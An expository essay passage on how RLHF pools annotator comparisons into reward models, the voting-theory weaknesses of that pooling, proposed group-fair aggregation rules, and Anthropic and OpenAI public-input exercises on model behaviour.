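### How pooling sets weights

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of answers, and the developer turns their choices into a model's behaviour in three steps:

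1. The developer assumes that an annotator prefers the first answer with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are the two answers' scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance.
2. A computer adjusts the scores until the annotators' actual choices are as likely as possible under that formula. Every comparison adds one term to the calculation, whoever made it.
3. The developer trains the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

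The second step sets the weights. Suppose two annotators work full time and supply 400 comparisons each, while eight others supply 25 each. The two full-timers want blunt answers to medical questions, and the other eight want gentle ones. Blunt answers win 800 of the 1,000 comparisons and get the higher score. The two outvote the eight because they worked more hours, although the developer never decided that they should.

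The developer could correct this by dividing each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons its annotator supplied, so that a full-timer's comparison counted 1/400 and a part-timer's 1/25. This requires a record of who made each comparison, and it makes only the annotators equal. Reward models learn from millions of human judgements (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*), but most of a model's users supply none of them. Those users' values count only if annotators happen to share them or the developer considers them in some other way.

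Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, pooling treats people exactly as a lottery among annotators would. They assume that:

- how much a person likes an answer is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features, such as length or warmth, though different people may weight the features differently;
- the trained model uses the same features and chooses between two answers with the probability in step 1;
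- training continues until no small adjustment would fit the comparisons better;
- the model meets the same mix of questions in use as in training.

For a question *z* with two possible answers, let *α*(*z*) be the first answer's features minus the second's. Let *μ*(*z*) be the share of comparisons that favour the first answer, and *q*(*z*) the trained model's chance of choosing it. Then

E[*q*(*z*)*α*(*z*)] = E[*μ*(*z*)*α*(*z*)],

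where E is the average over all questions. The equation holds because training stops adjusting a feature's weight only when the model's choices favour that feature exactly as much, on average, as the annotators' choices do. What each person gets from the model depends only on the left side. On average, then, everyone does as well as they would if someone answered each question by drawing one of the annotators' choices at random.

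If annotators always choose the answer they prefer, and each annotator's share of the comparisons is the same on every question, their chance of deciding the outcome equals that share. Each full-timer in the example has a 40% chance and each part-timer has a 2.5% chance. Annotators can gain by making more comparisons but not by lying about their preferences.

A lottery would give a 40% minority its way 40% of the time, but developers often push a model much further towards the majority in step 3. In an idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, an answer's final probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by *e*^(*β* × score), where *β* measures how strongly the developer pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. Suppose 60% of comparisons favour the blunt answer and the model originally gave both answers equally often. After training, it gives the blunt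 answer 1.5^*β* times as often as the gentle one, which is 60% of the time if *β* is 1, 77% if *β* is 3 and 98% if *β* is 10. Many developers also keep only the majority's choice on each comparison, which discards the minority's view before training starts. Giving each person the same number of comparisons therefore doesn't guarantee them equal influence.

### Where the pooled score fails

With three or more possible answers, pooling works much like a voting rule called the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each answer could have its own score and data were unlimited, the scores would rank answers by how often they beat a randomly chosen alternative.

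This can help a minority. Suppose 60 annotators rank a blunt answer first, a gentle one second and an evasive one last, while 40 rank gentle first, evasive second and blunt last. The blunt answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two. The gentle answer wins 40% of its comparisons with the blunt one and all of those with the evasive one, an average of 70%. No annotator ranked the gentle answer last, and it gets the highest score even though most preferred the blunt one.

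The result depends on which answers the annotators saw. A language model usually writes the answers, and it often writes several versions of the same one. If there are four almost identical blunt answers, each wins about half of its comparisons with the other three and 60% of the rest, for an average of 54%. The gentle answer's average falls to 52% because it now loses most of its comparisons with four blunt answers. A blunt answer therefore wins, although no annotator's preferences or weight changed. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but the developer then has to decide which answers are similar enough to count.

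More surprisingly, a reward model can score one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the other. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can happen with a broad class of fitting methods. It can happen because real reward models cannot give every answer its own score. They score answers by their features, and the weight on each feature has to fit all the comparisons at once. The Borda count never makes this error. The proof does not show that such cases are common.

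Pooling also loses information about how strongly people feel. If comparisons split evenly between two answers, nobody may care much, or two equal camps may care a great deal. A developer cannot distinguish these cases with one comparison per person, but under fairly mild conditions it can with two, provided it knows which two came from the same person.

The lottery has a similar weakness. If 99 people slightly prefer an answer that would badly hurt the hundredth, the lottery chooses that answer 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that lotteries of this kind can produce an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare, whatever chance they give each person. On four sets of real preferences, though, the researchers found only limited losses of welfare, because a few people with intense preferences rarely faced a large, mildly opposed majority.

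### Rules that protect groups

Personalisation avoids some of these conflicts. A user who wants blunt answers can have them without affecting anyone else. But personalisation doesn't help when a model's behaviour affects other people, for example when it advises a charity on where to send food.

In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) looked for a single ranking rule that gives every group influence in proportion to its numbers. They represent each person's values as an arrow whose direction shows how much weight the person puts on each feature. The usual way to combine arrows is to average them. Suppose 60% of people want shorter answers ranked first, 40% want longer ones first, and nobody cares how formal the answers are. The two groups' arrows point in opposite directions, so the average points the majority's way and the minority disagrees with every ranking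 it produces.

Baharav and colleagues instead use the angular mean, which is the direction with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to people's arrows. If it lies *t* degrees from the majority's arrow, the sum is

0.6*t*² + 0.4(180 − *t*)²,

which is smallest when *t* is 72. Two rules whose arrows are *d* degrees apart agree on a fraction 1 − *d*/180 of comparisons, provided the items' features are spread evenly in all directions. The majority therefore agrees with 60% of the rankings and the minority with 40%. Under the same condition, the angular mean always gives each group at least its proportional share of agreement on average.

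In this example, an arrow 72 degrees from "shorter" puts about three times as much weight on formality as on length. The model therefore ranks answers mostly by formality, which nobody cares about, so the ranking works like a lottery. When groups are less directly opposed, the compromise can rely more on features people care about.

The guarantee is also weak for individuals. In one test, Baharav and colleagues used 404 people's views on who should receive a donated kidney, and kept only the two features on which people differed most. Ordinary averaging gave the worst-off person 0.3 times their proportional share of agreement, while the angular mean gave everyone at least 3.3 times theirs. But one person's proportional share was 1 in 404, so that minimum amounts to agreement on less than 1% of comparisons. With the full set of features, people's views were similar enough that the choice of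 rule made little difference.

A group might care more about preventing the worst outcomes than about winning its share of decisions. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) gives groups a veto in proportion to their size. A group with a fraction *s* of the voters can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and all prefer the same set of other options to it, where that set is more than a fraction 1 − *s* of all the options. With ten options, a quarter of the voters can block one they all find unacceptable if they all prefer the same eight others. This is much weaker than the veto Madison complained about, because a small group cannot block everything until it gets what it wants.

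Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that setting a minimum for each person's welfare has the same effect as giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it, so protecting everyone from harm can require unequal weights. In a dataset of 2,387 people's preferences about language models' answers, equal weights left some people worse off than if the model had chosen answers at random. Preventing this lowered average welfare, mainly because of a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

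Someone still has to choose the minimum, the weights and the rule. Bachmann and colleagues observe that a few people at each developer now make most of these choices. They think groups may deserve different weights at different stages of development. They suggest that a deliberative council advised by experts could set these weights, but the council's members would need weights too.

### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

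In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults to draft a constitution, meaning a list of principles for training a model. The participants proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals using Polis, an online platform that sorted them into two groups by how they voted.

The researchers favoured principles that both groups supported. Their measure multiplied the two groups' levels of support, which gives the groups equal weight whatever their size. Suppose one group has 900 members and the other has 100. A principle with 90% support in the large group and 20% in the small one scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A principle with 60% support in both scores 0.36 and ranks higher, although 60% of all participants support it, compared with 83% for the first. Each member of the small group therefore has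 more influence than each member of the large one, much as residents of small states such as Delaware do in the US Senate.

Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's constitution and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. The company kept its own constitution for its products, but in 2024 it added one of the project's principles, about respecting people with disabilities.

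OpenAI ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people before the February 2025 update of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that these studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. For another study, described that August in *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English, which excluded most of the world's population. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, and explained the rankings.

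OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and found that participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, researchers and AI models proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI did not say how it weighted the participants. If it counted every ranking equally, someone who reviewed 20 prompts had four times the weight of someone who reviewed 5.

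OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt, and were less likely to change the Model Spec's highest-ranking rules. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) summarises the results. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content on any topic for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI declined to allow because of the risk of large-scale targeting. A large share wanted erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but said it needed more research and safeguards first. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

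In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, published a dataset that shows why those participants preferred some answers to others. For each prompt, participants had rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10. They could also write and rate criteria of their own, which nobody else saw. In this research for OpenAI, Hitzig and colleagues scored models' answers against these criteria. They weighted each criterion by

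average rating × (number of raters)^¼.

The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, with diminishing returns, as intended, but it greatly reduces the weight of each rater. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it counts for 5 × 2 = 10, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 also counts for 10. Each point from the lone author counts eight times as much as a point from one of the 16. Participants who wrote their own criteria gained influence over the score, as did those who habitually gave extreme ratings.

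A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that don't conflict. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, it left out both one participant's request for no religious commentary and another's request for the Islamic context.

To check the scores, the researchers asked 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. OpenAI released the dataset as a research tool and did not commit to following the criteria, which it says represent the participants' views and not its own.

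### What would count as a test

None of the participants in these exercises could stop a company from doing as it liked. If someone who objected to the weights quit, the company would lose one response in a thousand. The companies also had little reason to oppose equal weighting, because they could reject any result. Their willingness to consult people on roughly equal terms is therefore weak evidence that they would accept binding equal weights.

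These exercises came closest to a conflict when OpenAI refused to allow tailored political content, and the company's view prevailed. Its reasons may have been good, since participants had judged individual answers without considering what would happen if millions of people used the same feature. But participants had no way to insist on their own view, so the episode is not evidence that equal weighting breaks down under pressure either.

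A test of whether equal weighting is stable needs a party that could refuse it and would lose something by accepting. For example, a developer could promise to follow an equally weighted vote on a question where it might lose revenue, and give an outside body the power to enforce the promise for a year. The developer's behavior after that year would show whether it accepted the weights or had followed them only because it had to. A vote open to everyone would also need a way to prove that each voter was a distinct person, a problem that a recruited panel of 1,000 largely avoids.

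Several governments that could each train their own model could instead share one that gives equal weight to all their citizens. This arrangement would be tested when the most powerful government lost a decision it cared about. If that government stayed in the project, and stayed again after the next model, that would be good evidence that equal weighting is stable. If it left, equal weighting would not necessarily be the cause, because partnerships also fail for other reasons. Comparing the project with a similar one that weighted votes by funding would help identify the cause.

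Members could also vote, under the existing weights, on whether to change them. The vote should come after they know which decisions they have lost, because Barberà and Jackson's voters accepted majority rule only until they learned who was cautious and who was eager. A developer could run a simpler version now by publishing each country's share of its training comparisons and inviting objections. If countries with small shares demanded more and those with large shares resisted, the developer would learn from their arguments which weightings people find natural when they know their own position.

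Even if a test succeeds, its result might not hold for a more powerful AI. A government that accepts defeat over how a chatbot discusses politics might not accept it over how an AI allocates land or controls weapons. The most useful evidence would come from a series of decisions with rising stakes, including some that leave the losers much worse off.
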